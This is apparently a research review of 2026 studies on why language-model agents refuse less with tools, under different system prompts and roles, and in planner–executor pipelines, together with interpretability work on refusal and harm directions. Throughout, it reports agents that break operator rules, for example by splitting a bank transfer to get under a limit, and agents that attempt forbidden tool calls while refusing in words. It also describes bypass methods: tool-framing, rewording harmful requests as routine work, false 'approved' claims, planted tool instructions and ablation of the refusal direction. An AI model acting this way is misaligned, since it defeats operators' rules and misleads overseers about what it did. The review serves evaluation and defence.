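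*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compared 1,040 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair states a harmful aim directly, and the other expresses it as a series of tool operations. A separate model checked that the two had the same meaning. With instructions that cast the model as an agent, the refusal rate fell from 85.2% to 45.0% in gpt-oss-20b, from 76.9% to 46.3% in DeepSeek-Chat and from 80.7% to 69.9% in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

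The drop for gpt-oss-20b is twice the 20 points that Rodríguez and colleagues found for the same model. The requests differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but the drop could well be larger because breaking a harmful aim into ordinary-looking steps hides it. The pattern across types of harm fits this explanation. Compliance with requests involving fraud or discrimination exceeded 50%, while refusal of hate speech remained high. Fraud can be split into steps that each look like office work, but splitting up a request for hate speech doesn't hide the hateful text.

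Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, wrote sets of matched requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each set had a chat version, a version that named specific tools, and a version that named tools and added pressure. They tested five open models and used fixed rules to identify unsafe calls, such as one that requests protected health data or leaves a required approval field empty. Their main measure is the share of requests refused in chat for which the tool version led to an unsafe call. Qwen3-14B refused about 289 of 384 harmful requests in chat and made an unsafe call for about 150 of those, or 52%. The other models ranged from 10% to 29% without added pressure.

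In the same data, a model's refusals in chat were of little use in predicting which requests it would refuse as an agent. Qwen3-14B made unsafe calls for 52% of the requests it had refused in chat and for 54% of all requests. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 23% and 29%. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the wording along with the tools, so they can't say which caused the difference between chat and agent behavior.

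Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, gave models the same prompts with and without tools. The models acted for a bank that forbade transfers above $1,000 and also forbade splitting larger sums to get around the limit. The requests were for ordinary business, so the test measures obedience to an operator's rule more than refusal of harmful requests. With tools, Llama 3.1 70B broke the rule in 63% of baseline runs and in 85% of runs where the request presented the transfer as an internal adjustment. The corresponding figures for Mistral 7B were 0% and 76%. In one example, a model refused a $2,000 transfer in chat, but with tools it sent $1,000 twice.

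The rate of forbidden transfers without tools was zero because the models had no way to make transfers. A fairer comparison uses the models' advice in chat. Llama never suggested breaking the rule there, so its behaviour did change with tools. Mistral gave rule-breaking advice in 18% of the chats that described an emergency, and made or attempted forbidden transfers in the same share of emergency runs with tools. The abstract is therefore wrong that both models complied perfectly in text, and there is no sign that tools made Mistral more likely to break the rule in emergencies.

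As Rodríguez and colleagues point out, the study also lacks a condition in which the model can see the tools but has to answer in words. Without that condition, its results can't separate the effect of seeing a tool from the effect of being able to use it.

Yu and colleagues also argue that safeguards which block actions hide how often a model attempts them. When a request required some arithmetic, Llama attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of runs with blocking and completed one in 41% of runs without blocking. Blocking can't have caused the lower figure, because those runs had no blocking. The argument for counting attempts is still sound, but this comparison doesn't support it.

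### Refusing in words after a forbidden call

An agent can also call a tool and write a refusal in the same run. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) traces this problem through earlier work. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues tested a GPT-4o browser agent, which pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours that the model refused in chat. People had rewritten the prompts, so the browser alone did not produce this figure. *AgentHarm* (2025) measured both how often agents refused and how much of each harmful task they completed. It found models surprisingly compliant and noted that a refusal sometimes came after several tool calls. But if an agent refuses 60% of tasks and completes 80%, the two figures don't show how often it did both in one run.

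Cartagena and Teixeira built a benchmark to count these cases. They tested six models in six professional settings, such as a drug trial, a school and a law firm, with mock tools that return invented personal data. Most of the harmful scenarios try to talk the model round, for example by claiming authority or an emergency. The 17,420 records include 3,887 from legitimate requests, which serve as a check on the scoring. There are four main measures:

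- A run is TC-safe if the model attempts no forbidden tool call.
- It is T-safe if the final message contains a refusal and none of the personal data.
- It counts as GAP if it is T-safe but not TC-safe. The model refused in words but had attempted the forbidden call.
- It counts as LEAK if the model attempted a forbidden call and personal data appears in the text.

Fixed rules produce all four, so no language model has to judge the calls. Because the benchmark has no condition without tools, it can show that a model's words and actions differ but not that tools caused the difference.

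GPT-5.2 had the most GAP cases. With a system prompt that encouraged tool use, it refused in 266 final messages, but in 211 of those runs (79.3%) it had also attempted a forbidden call. The figure for Claude Sonnet 4.5 under the same prompt was 7.2%. A system prompt that stressed safety reduced the number of GAP cases, but 219 remained across the six models.

Cartagena and Teixeira describe such models as refusing and acting "simultaneously", but their scoring doesn't show this, because the final message comes after all the tool calls. A model might look up patient records, see what they contain and then decline to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge this possibility, but reply that the call is itself the violation, since a real system would send the query at once. That is a good reason to count the call as unsafe, but it doesn't show whether the model intended to refuse when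 it made the call. They also note that 167 of the 219 cases involved only one forbidden call, which they think is hard to attribute to exploration. But we would expect a model that changes course to make one call and then refuse.

Late refusals are also likely because software blocked the forbidden calls in a third of the runs, returning a denial and removing personal data from the tools' output. After a denial, a model may well write that it cannot provide the records, and the scoring could count this as a refusal. The published rates imply about 1,000 GAP cases in total, and the two-thirds of runs without blocking account for 511 of them, so the runs with blocking must have supplied about half. Blocking kept personal data out of the models' answers, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often with it as without.

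Another paper by Yu, Carroll and Bentley, *When Saying "No" Is Not Enough* (2026), provides better evidence on the order of events. It reports that agents proposed unsafe actions after refusing in words, and that preventing execution did not always stop these proposals. Because the proposals came after the refusals, a late decision to refuse can't explain them. Some agents therefore do fail to act on their own refusals, but the GAP rates probably overstate how often this happens.

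### The same tools under different system prompts

Cartagena and Teixeira also varied the end of the system prompt while keeping the tools the same. The neutral version told the model to use the available tools to help the user. The safety version also told it to check first whether an action was authorised, and to explain itself instead of calling a tool if a request seemed to violate privacy rules. The third version told the model to call tools proactively. The table shows the share of harmful scenarios in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

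| TC-safe runs, % | Neutral | Safety | Encourages tools | Range, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80 | 95 | 74 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 31 | 73 | 16 | 57 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33 | 57 | 24 | 33 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21 | 38 | 50 | 29 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30 | 64 | 25 | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 23 | 60 | 15 | 45 |

A few sentences thus changed GPT-5.2's result by 57 points with the tools unchanged. The agent prompt had a small effect in the study by Rodríguez and colleagues, but their models had no tools in that condition, which may explain the difference. Gupta and colleagues, whose models did have tools, also found that a safety prompt helped all five. It cut the share of chat refusals that turned into unsafe tool calls from 25% to 3% in Gemma 3 27B, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B.

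The user's wording mattered less. Cartagena and Teixeira wrote two versions of each request, one naming the tools and one describing only the goal. The difference was significant only for GPT-5.2, which was about 10 points less safe when the user named the tools. At least in these scenarios, the models did not make forbidden calls merely because the user had named a tool.

The safety prompt worked mainly by stopping models from using tools. GPT-5.2 made no tool calls in 22% of runs with the neutral prompt and 67% with the safety prompt. In runs with at least one call, its TC-safe rate rose only from 11% to 15%. Under the neutral prompt, all six models had similarly low rates in such runs, between 11% and 24%. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude, which made no call in 74% of runs, led because it avoided tools rather than because it had better judgment.

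This seems too harsh, because agents refuse harmful requests by making no call, so leaving out the runs without calls leaves out most of the successful refusals. The scoring also lowers the remaining rates, since in four of the six settings any call to a tool that reads sensitive data counts as forbidden. A fair comparison would also need to show how often a model completes legitimate tasks, to tell whether it avoids tools only when a request is harmful or whenever it can.

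DeepSeek V3.2 shows that avoiding tools isn't always a sign of better judgment. It was the only model that became safer when the prompt encouraged tool use, going from 21% to 50% safe. But the encouragement led it to make fewer calls, and the share of runs with none rose from 7% to 35%. When it did use a tool, it was only slightly safer than before. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why.

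## Experiments that change which role or agent a message comes from

A scaffold also determines where a message appears to come from. The same sentence can reach a model as a system prompt, a user's request, a tool's output or a task from another agent, and this may change whether the model acts on it.

### The instruction hierarchy

Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed ranking roles by authority, from system text down to tool output. Under their proposal, a model should still follow a lower-ranked instruction that fits the goals and rules set by higher-ranked ones. For example, a developer's car-sales bot should speak Spanish if a user asks it to. If the user tells it to sell a car for one dollar, it should ignore the instruction and carry on, or refuse if it can't carry on.

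Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to prioritize instructions from higher-ranked roles. For compatible instructions, they split a request into parts, such as "write a poem" and "use Spanish", put the parts in different roles and trained the model to answer as if it had received the whole request at once. When instructions conflicted, they trained it to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one. They treated every instruction the model found while browsing as conflicting. The model became more robust to many attacks, but it also ignored or refused some harmless requests.

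The hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, but a model should also refuse harmful user requests that conflict with nothing in the system prompt. Most tests of the hierarchy use harmless conflicts, so they provide little evidence about refusal in general. They are still relevant to restrictions that developers write into system prompts. They are also relevant to mislabelled text because, as He, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Context Gets Root*, a model trained on the hierarchy gives more influence to whatever the scaffold puts in a privileged role.

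### Do models follow the higher role?

Models did poorly in early tests. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, gave six models pairs of conflicting formatting rules, such as "at least 10 sentences" in the system message and "less than 5 sentences" in the user message. The models obeyed the system message from 6.8% of the time (Llama 3.1 8B) to 47.0% (GPT-4o). Labelling the two rules and stating which took priority helped a great deal, and worked about as well in the user message as in the system message.

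Newer models follow the higher-ranked instruction more often, at least when the conflicting instruction comes from a user. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts. In some, a user asks for something the system prompt forbids. In others, a tool's output contains an instruction the user never gave. The table shows how often the model followed the higher-ranked instruction.

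| Model | System over user, % | User over tool, % |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 98.3 | 97.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 100.0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 92.7 | 61.2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 79.8 | 65.9 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 60.4 | 5.4 |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6 | 69.6 |

A model can resist instructions from users and still obey instructions from tools, as Grok 4.20 does. The averages for tools also combine serious and trivial failures. Models kept to the user's wishes in 49.8% of cases where the planted instruction concerned format, such as the language of the reply, and in 80.3% of cases where it was meant to extract information. Adding a detailed warning about planted instructions to the system prompt raised Grok's score against tools from 31.0% to 88.9%, but left Qwen's at about 5%.

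### Role, position or label

Besides having a different role, a system prompt comes before the user message and usually reads like a policy. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated these differences by keeping each instruction's text fixed and changing only how it reached the model. They collected 1.89 million replies from 14 open-weight models.

When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with a later instruction, Qwen 3 models followed the policy 6% to 17% of the time, Qwen 3.5 models 12% to 42%, and the two gpt-oss models 63% and 76%. These figures exclude replies that followed neither. Including those replies lowers the smaller gpt-oss model's figure to about 35%. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on the instruction hierarchy, which could explain why it followed the policy more often than Qwen, but its chat format is also different.

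Laddha and colleagues then compared sending the same policy in the real system message with sending it in a user message, labelled as the operator's. In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the policy 6 to 49 percentage points less often when it was in the system message. This drop may be due to tool schemas rather than the system role itself. The chat templates put the schemas in the system turn alongside the policy, and the drop did not occur in formatting tasks, which had no such tools.

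In the tasks closest to refusal, the model had to decide whether to decline a restricted but harmless action. Across these tasks and others about the order of steps, gpt-oss followed the policy 19 to 26 points more often when the policy came from its real role. So the role carries authority in some models and tasks, but a developer can't assume that it will.

Position had a large but inconsistent effect of its own. Models followed the first of two conflicting instructions 72% to 95% of the time when both were in the same message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) reports similar inconsistency for long lists of writing rules. Moving the list from the system prompt to the user message made two models follow the rules better and two follow them worse, with no clear difference in Claude Sonnet 5.

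Training may be one source of these position effects. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to treat user messages as data for the task in the system prompt. They trained it only on harmless examples, so that it couldn't succeed by memorising what attacks look like. On one set of attacks, its rate of correct behaviour rose from 10% to 90%. But when they swapped the contents of the two roles, the outputs hardly changed, because the model had learned to obey certain kinds of task whichever role they came from.

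Training on swapped examples reduced this problem, but the model had also learned to rely on position. When Wang and colleagues put general sentences, such as "You are an AI assistant", before the main instruction in the system prompt, the model's rate of correct behaviour fell from 100% to below 50% in a test where the user tries to make it output a particular word. Inserting blank tokens had a similar effect, as did changing only the numbers that encode each token's position. The model apparently treated text near the start as more authoritative, whatever its role. An agent's safety rules often come after long instructions about other matters, so this reliance on position could weaken them. However, the evidence comes mainly from one small model.

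Wang and colleagues also tested refusal directly by giving GPT-3.5 system prompts with rules about when to refuse, followed by requests that broke those rules. They added a line telling the model to ignore the rules, either in the user message or in the system prompt. The ordinary model refused 100% of the time with the line in the user message and 74% with it in the system prompt. A version fine-tuned on hierarchy data refused 99.8% and 99.2% of the time. Hierarchy training had made the model less sensitive to the role, perhaps because it had learned to react to the wording of an attack wherever it appeared. How a model should handle a self-contradictory system prompt is debatable, so the ordinary model's 74% isn't clearly better. But the test shows that a high refusal rate against users doesn't prove that a model tracks roles. Role probes are needed to investigate whether a model fails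 to register a role or registers it but gives it little weight, because behaviour alone can't distinguish the two.

### The same advice from a tool or a system prompt

Tool output ranks lowest in the hierarchy, yet some agents respond to it far more than to the system prompt. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, studied when search agents admit that they have no answer. They made harmless questions unanswerable by removing every passage containing the answer from the search index, so the right response was "unknown".

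In one condition, the system prompt included an instruction to answer "unknown" rather than guess if the search results held no evidence. In another, instead of its usual passages, the tool returned a notice that it had found no reliable results and that the index might not contain the information. A second version of the notice also included advice to try a different query or answer "unknown".

| Answered "unknown", % | No intervention | System prompt | Tool notice | Tool notice with advice |
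|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.4 | 32.3 | 83.7 | 92.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | 1.4 | 17.3 | 3.2 | 5.9 |

For the three agents in the top row, the tool notice worked much better than the system prompt, probably mainly because it replaced the irrelevant passages rather than because of its role. Agents with the system-prompt instruction still saw those passages and often copied an answer from them. The three agents answered "unknown" 79.4% of the time when given an empty list of results without a notice, but only 29.2% of the time when given a warning followed by the usual passages.

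Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 mostly answered from memory, and were right on 39% of the questions after a notice. The notice didn't forbid this, so they weren't exactly disobeying it. They also responded more to the system prompt than to the tool's advice, which is consistent with the hierarchy, but even the system prompt usually didn't stop them from answering. Search-R1, a smaller model trained specifically to search, answered "unknown" less than 1% of the time after a notice and often reported findings it had never received.

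### Harmful requests that pass through a planner

In many scaffolds, one agent plans the work and another, the executor, carries it out. The executor may never see the user's request. *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests how this setup affects compliance with harmful requests. It uses five conditions, because comparing only a direct call with a planner–executor pair would mix several changes.

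The researchers wrote 30 harmful requests in two forms. One is explicit, such as an order to send money to an attacker. The other presents the same act as routine work, such as paying a vendor's invoice. Because they wrote both forms themselves, the effect of the rewording is separate from anything the planner does.

The planner turned requests into steps for the executor. In one condition, the executor received the planner's output as an ordinary user message. In the two pipeline conditions, the executor's system prompt also included a statement that the planner had "validated and approved" the task and an instruction to carry out each step. The planner was GPT-4o-mini when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the executor, and Claude Haiku 4.5 otherwise. No tools were connected, so compliance means the executor wrote out the harmful action or claimed to have done it.

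| Executor's compliance, % | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit request, direct | 43.3 | 17.8 | 8.9 | 35.6 |
| Reworded request, direct | 64.4 | 25.6 | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| Reworded request, planner's output as a user message | 41.1 | 25.6 | 27.8 | 41.1 |
| Explicit request, full pipeline | 31.1 | 1.1 | 37.8 | 43.3 |
| Reworded request, full pipeline | 43.3 | 8.9 | 38.9 | 56.7 |

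Liu and colleagues estimate three effects by subtracting one condition from another. The effect of rewording is the second row minus the first, the effect of the planner is the third minus the second, and the effect of the claim of approval is the fifth minus the third.

Gemini looked safest in direct calls, but its compliance rose from 8.9% to 38.9% in the full pipeline. Rewording accounts for 14 points of this rise, the planner for 4 and the claim of approval for 11. This breakdown depends on the order of the changes. Gemini complied with 37.8% of the explicit requests in the full pipeline, so once the planner and the claim of approval were in place, rewording added only about one point.

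GPT-4o-mini's compliance was 43.3% both in direct calls with explicit requests and in the full pipeline with reworded ones. The rates matched because rewording raised compliance by 21 points, the planner lowered it by 23, and the claim of approval added 2. A tester who compared only the two rates would wrongly conclude that the pipeline had no effect.

Liu and colleagues attribute the planner's protective effect mainly to refusal. On explicit requests, GPT-4o-mini complied 6.3% of the time when the Claude planner refused and 78.6% of the time when the planner wrote steps. But the 23-point drop was measured on reworded requests, and the planner refused only 8.9% of those, compared with 46.7% of explicit ones. Its refusals can therefore explain at most about nine of the 23 points. Caveats or other changes in the planner's steps may account for some of the rest. The 78.6% figure also doesn't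 show that the planner's steps made requests more dangerous, because the planner had probably refused the most obviously harmful requests, leaving those that GPT-4o-mini was more likely to accept anyway.

The choice of planner also affects compliance. When Gemini planned for itself, its compliance in the full pipeline reached 75.6%. The executor's instructions had a similarly large effect. In a separate test with reworded requests, telling the executor to evaluate the planner's output independently cut compliance from 60.0% to 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and from 60.0% to 23.3% for DeepSeek. A single sentence in the executor's instructions may therefore restore much of its tendency to refuse.

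With only 30 requests, none of the three separate effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Liu and colleagues added 84 requests adapted from other benchmarks, and rewording then had a clear effect for three executors, 16 points for both GPT-4o-mini and Gemini and 24 for DeepSeek, but almost none for Claude. The pipeline's total effect was less stable. In the added requests alone, it was positive and significant only for Gemini, at 10 points. The size of the effects also depends on which language model judges compliance, and the main judge counted more answers as compliant than two alternatives did.

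A more basic objection is that a reworded request may no longer be recognisably harmful. An executor that pays a plausible invoice might be doing what any careful employee would. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no person checked whether each pair still described the same harm, so the rewording effect may partly reflect missing information rather than weaker refusal.

### Does delegation itself weaken refusal?

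In *Delegated Misalignment*, Ying, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested larger and newer models on 49 hazardous tasks. Each model received the tasks first on its own and then as a "principal" that could delegate them to a second copy of itself, the "subordinate".

| Share of tasks, % | Model alone fully complies | Subordinate fully executes its instruction | Principal passes on harmful intent |
|---|---|---|---|
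| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.6 | 77.6 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3-Max | 14.3 | 63.3 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5 | 22.4 | 36.7 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.5 | 28.6 | 2.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.5 | 20.4 | 16.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 20.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 |

The second column counts every instruction that the subordinate carries out in full, even if the principal has removed the harmful part, so a higher figure there than in the first column may not reflect more harm. Ying and colleagues nevertheless conclude from comparing the two columns that delegation greatly increases harm in most models. GPT-5's principal passed on harmful intent in only 2% of tasks, so most of the 36.7% could be harmless work. Ying and colleagues take the gap between these two figures as a sign that principals often fail to remove the harm completely, which may be true but would mean that the labels in the third column are wrong.

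DeepSeek's increase is harder to dismiss, since its principal passed on harmful intent in 65.3% of tasks. When the subordinate also had simulated tools, it made malicious calls in the same share of tasks. However, the principal's prompt pressured it to finish the job, while the model working alone had no such pressure. Without the pressure, DeepSeek's principal passed on harmful intent in 28.6% of tasks, slightly below the 30.6% in which the model complied fully on its own. Most of the increase may therefore come from the pressure rather than from delegation.

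Claude showed the opposite result because its principal agent refused most tasks outright. Adding a second agent gives a system another chance to refuse as well as another chance to fail. When tools were available, the principal delegated more often, but the subordinate agent refused most of the tasks it received and made no malicious tool calls.

### Restrictions that weaken in a handoff

An executor can also act wrongly because the message it receives has lost a restriction. In *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this with invented office tasks. In one, a company wants to send a summary to a vendor but lacks the required security approval. A reviewing agent sees the full policy and correctly identifies the problem. Another model call then writes a handoff note, and an executor chooses an action based on the note without seeing the policy.

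In each of the main experiment's 1,296 runs, the reviewer made a correct finding. Sun and colleagues varied how the handoff presented that finding. They counted a restriction as deactivated if the note dropped it or made it optional, and separately counted forbidden actions by the executor.

| Type of handoff | Restriction deactivated, % | Forbidden action, % |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction passed on directly | 0.0 | 0.0 |
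| Approval left for a later agent to sort out | 76.7 | 60.8 |
| Finding summarised through several stages | 97.2 | 31.9 |
| Summary that keeps fixed fields for the restriction | 27.8 | 0.0 |

In one example, the note still mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality to complete later. The executor noticed that the approval was missing but didn't treat this as a reason to stop, and it asked to send the summary.

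This follows partly from the design, because the executor's instructions told it to treat the note as authoritative and not to let mere caveats block an action. The researchers also chose how the handoffs changed, so the figures don't measure how often real agents weaken restrictions unprompted. Models also differed widely. GPT-5.4-mini chose no forbidden actions in the main experiment, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning on chose them in 58.3% of runs.

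Sun and colleagues then tested two remedies on 64 handoff notes, most of them damaged. Without a remedy, executors chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. Restoring the full restriction to the note reduced this to zero. Telling the executor to check for authorisation, without changing the note, reduced it to 1.6%. This second remedy protects this executor, but any other agent that reads the note still gets the weakened restriction.

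A small check ran each type of handoff eight times in AutoGen and eight times in LangGraph, two software frameworks for connecting agents. With the restriction passed on directly, neither framework produced a forbidden action. When the note left approval for a later agent, there were six forbidden actions in AutoGen and five in LangGraph. After a summary through several stages, there were six in AutoGen and seven in LangGraph. The problem can therefore occur in both frameworks, but eight runs are far too few to show which one handles it better.

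## Measurements inside the model

Refusal rates show that tools, templates and roles can change a model's behaviour, but not how. With an open-weight model, researchers can also record the activations while the model reads a request, or alter them and see how the answer changes. The results support three explanations. The model may detect harm but be less likely to refuse, it may misidentify the speaker, or its refusals may depend on particular positions in the text, such as the first words of the answer.

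### What researchers can read and change

An activation is a long list of numbers, so researchers can treat it as a point in a space with many dimensions. To find a direction for harm, Rodríguez and colleagues subtract one average activation from another, as Budathoki and colleagues did. They write this difference-in-means method as

r = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

where μ₁ is the average for harmful requests and μ₀ the average for harmless ones. Dividing by the length of the difference gives r a length of 1. The dot product of r and a new activation x is a single number, a reading of how far x lies along the direction. If harmful requests usually have higher readings, the activations contain information about harm. That doesn't prove that the model uses this information, and the reading may partly reflect something that accompanies harm, such as the topic.

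To test whether the model uses it, researchers can remove a direction, again as Budathoki and colleagues did. In this procedure, known as directional ablation, they replace x with

x − λ(x · r)r

With λ = 1, this removes the part of x that lies along r, and higher values subtract more than that part. Researchers can also add a multiple of r to x, which they call steering. If either change makes refusals disappear or appear, r affects refusal, though other things may too.

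In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested chat models that refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. The models refused far fewer after the researchers removed one direction from their activations at every layer and token. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless instructions. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), however, later found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*. Refusals on safety grounds resembled each other more than they resembled refusals over missing abilities. This difference matters when a model has no tools and may decline for that reason. Steering along any of these directions still led to a similar trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

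Models also seem to represent harmfulness and refusal separately. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a different direction for each in the model's activations. At the last token of the user's instruction, activations cluster by whether the request is harmful, while at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template's closing markers, they cluster by whether the model will refuse.

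To test the difference, Zhao and colleagues followed harmless requests with a question about whether the prompt could cause harm. Steering along the harm direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction left it at "No". The change to "Certainly" is good evidence, because the same steering makes a model refuse when the question is left out. The unchanged "No" is weaker evidence, because the refusal direction promotes words of refusal and "No" may be one of them. The answer could therefore have stayed the same even if the model had judged the request harmful.

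### Recognising harm but refusing less

Rodríguez and colleagues computed one harm direction for conversation and another for tool calls, using activations from the last position before the answer. They tested each direction on requests not used to compute it. They report AUROC, the probability that a random harmful request has a higher reading than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. The table lists the models by how much of their refusal they lost with tools, largest loss first.

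| | Harm score, conversation | Harm score, tool call | Cosine similarity of the two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.947 | 0.892 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.944 | 0.921 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.54 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.930 | 0.820 | 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.937 | 0.887 | 0.26 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.917 | 0.892 | 0.22 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.811 | 0.735 | 0.71 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.911 | 0.890 | 0.25 |

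The scores were a little lower with tools but still well above chance. The direction from conversation also worked on tool calls, with scores between 0.758 and 0.913. The models at the top of the table don't have the lowest scores with tools, which is evidence against the idea that tools weaken refusal by hiding the harm. For example, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B have almost the same score, although Llama lost far more of its refusals.

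The harm direction can't measure only refusal. When asked for a tool call, Llama-3.1-8B refused fewer than 10% of harmful requests, yet its activations still separated them from harmless ones. The direction may still partly reflect refusal, because the models refused nearly all harmful requests in conversation, which made the "harmful" and "refused" groups almost identical. The measurements also come from the position where Zhao and colleagues found that activations cluster by behaviour.

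The result was even starker in the test on private information, where Llama-3.1-8B with tools refused almost none of the requests to disclose such information, yet its harm score was 0.977. That score is less impressive than it looks, because each harmless request explicitly asked for a message with no private or confidential information, and a probe could have picked up that wording.

The low similarities in the last column show that the models represent harm differently in the two settings. Two estimates from the same setting had a similarity of at least 0.94. But the size of this difference does little to predict how much refusal falls, which differs between Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-31B even though both have a similarity of 0.22.

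Rodríguez and colleagues then plotted each model's refusal rate against its harm readings. The rate was fairly flat in conversation, but with tools it was low at low readings and then rose steeply. The researchers define the refusal threshold as the reading at which a model refuses half the time. This threshold was higher with tools. In conversation, five of the eight models had a threshold below the reading of every harmful request in the test.

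An example with invented numbers shows how a higher refusal threshold differs from a failure to recognise harm. Suppose harm readings run from 0 to 10, and a request for a forged invoice has a reading of 5. In conversation, the model's threshold is 2, so it refuses. With tools, the threshold is 6, so the model forges the invoice even though the reading is still 5. It still refuses to plan a poisoning, which has a reading of 9. If tools had instead made the model fail to recognise the harm, the threshold would have stayed at 2 and the invoice's reading would have dropped to, say, 1.

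In the real data, refusal rates for the one-third of requests with the lowest readings were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools than without. The gap was smaller for the one-third with the highest readings, though it shrank least in Llama-3.1-8B.

The higher threshold partly restates the lower refusal rate. If the harm readings cover a similar range in both settings and the model refuses less in one, the reading at which it refuses half the time has to be higher there. The analysis also shows that refusal with tools still depends on the harm reading, and that refusals fall most among requests with lower readings.

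Comparing thresholds also assumes that a reading of 5 means the same thing in both settings. In the seven dense models (all but gpt-oss-20b), which use all their weights for every token, tools lowered the reading of 81% to 100% of requests. But Rodríguez and colleagues found that the shift along the harm direction was not unusual compared with shifts along 400 random directions. Tools apparently move activations in general, so a lower reading need not mean that the model represents a request as less harmful, and equal readings in the two settings need not mean that it represents the harm equally.

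### Different neurons, and refusals that break sooner

Rodríguez and colleagues also measured how much more individual neurons in four late layers added to the activation along the harm direction for harmful requests than for harmless ones. In the dense models, two halves of the requests from the same setting gave nearly the same pattern across neurons, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. The correlations between conversation and tool calls were only 0.11 to 0.45.

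They then identified the neurons that contributed much more in one setting than in the other, and disabled them by fixing each at its average value for harmless requests. Disabling a setting's own neurons lowered its harm reading more than disabling the other setting's neurons, or random neurons that contributed about as much. This held in all seven dense models when the groups had at least 800 neurons. The models therefore use partly different neurons to represent harm in the two settings.

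This test measured the harm reading rather than refusal, so it doesn't show that disabling the neurons would stop a model from refusing. A similar test on attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, gave mixed results. In 8 of 28 comparisons, disabling the other setting's heads had the larger effect. The neuron result didn't hold in gpt-oss-20b.

Refusals with tools were easier to break by changing the model's internals, as they were in the automatic search for added text. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model refused both with and without tools, and removed more and more of a refusal direction by raising λ. They stopped before λ was high enough to keep the model from doing harmless tasks. In every model where refusal failed in both settings, it failed at a lower λ with tools. They call this result only suggestive, because the direction may fit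 one setting better than the other.

This fragility may simply be the higher threshold measured in another way. In the invented example, the poisoning request is 7 points above the threshold in conversation but only 3 points above it with tools, so a smaller change would get it accepted.

If a model recognises harm but no longer reliably refuses, training might restore the link between the two. *HARC* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method that couples the harm and refusal directions at positions in both the prompt and the answer, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability. If such training also narrowed the gap between conversation and tool calls, that would be good evidence that a weakened link causes the gap.

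### Misjudging who is speaking

A higher refusal threshold concerns harmful requests from users. An agent that obeys a command hidden in a web page may instead have misidentified the source of the text. Ye and colleagues built role probes to test this.

Ordinary conversations are poor training data for such a probe because users, models and tools produce different kinds of text. The probe might learn to recognise questions instead of the user's role token. Ye and colleagues avoided this by placing each passage of web text in all five roles: system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool. Since the words were identical, the probe could learn only how the role tokens changed the activations. The trained probe estimates the probability of each role for every token in a new text.

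They first tried the probe on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b. It gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% after they removed all the role tokens, and 85% after they wrapped the whole conversation in user tags. The probe therefore classified text that sounded like reasoning as reasoning, regardless of how it was tagged.

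The researchers then put the users' text from 200 real conversations inside tool tags. In four open models, the average probability that this text came from a user was still 76% to 88%, and the probability that it was tool output never exceeded 20%. In one model, changing the label from user to tool lowered the user probability only from 99.7% to 87.6%.

The role tokens affect the activations, since otherwise the probe could not have learned anything from the web text. The result shows that when style and label conflict, style has more influence on the directions the probe reads. Information about the true label might still be present elsewhere in the activations, where this probe would not detect it.

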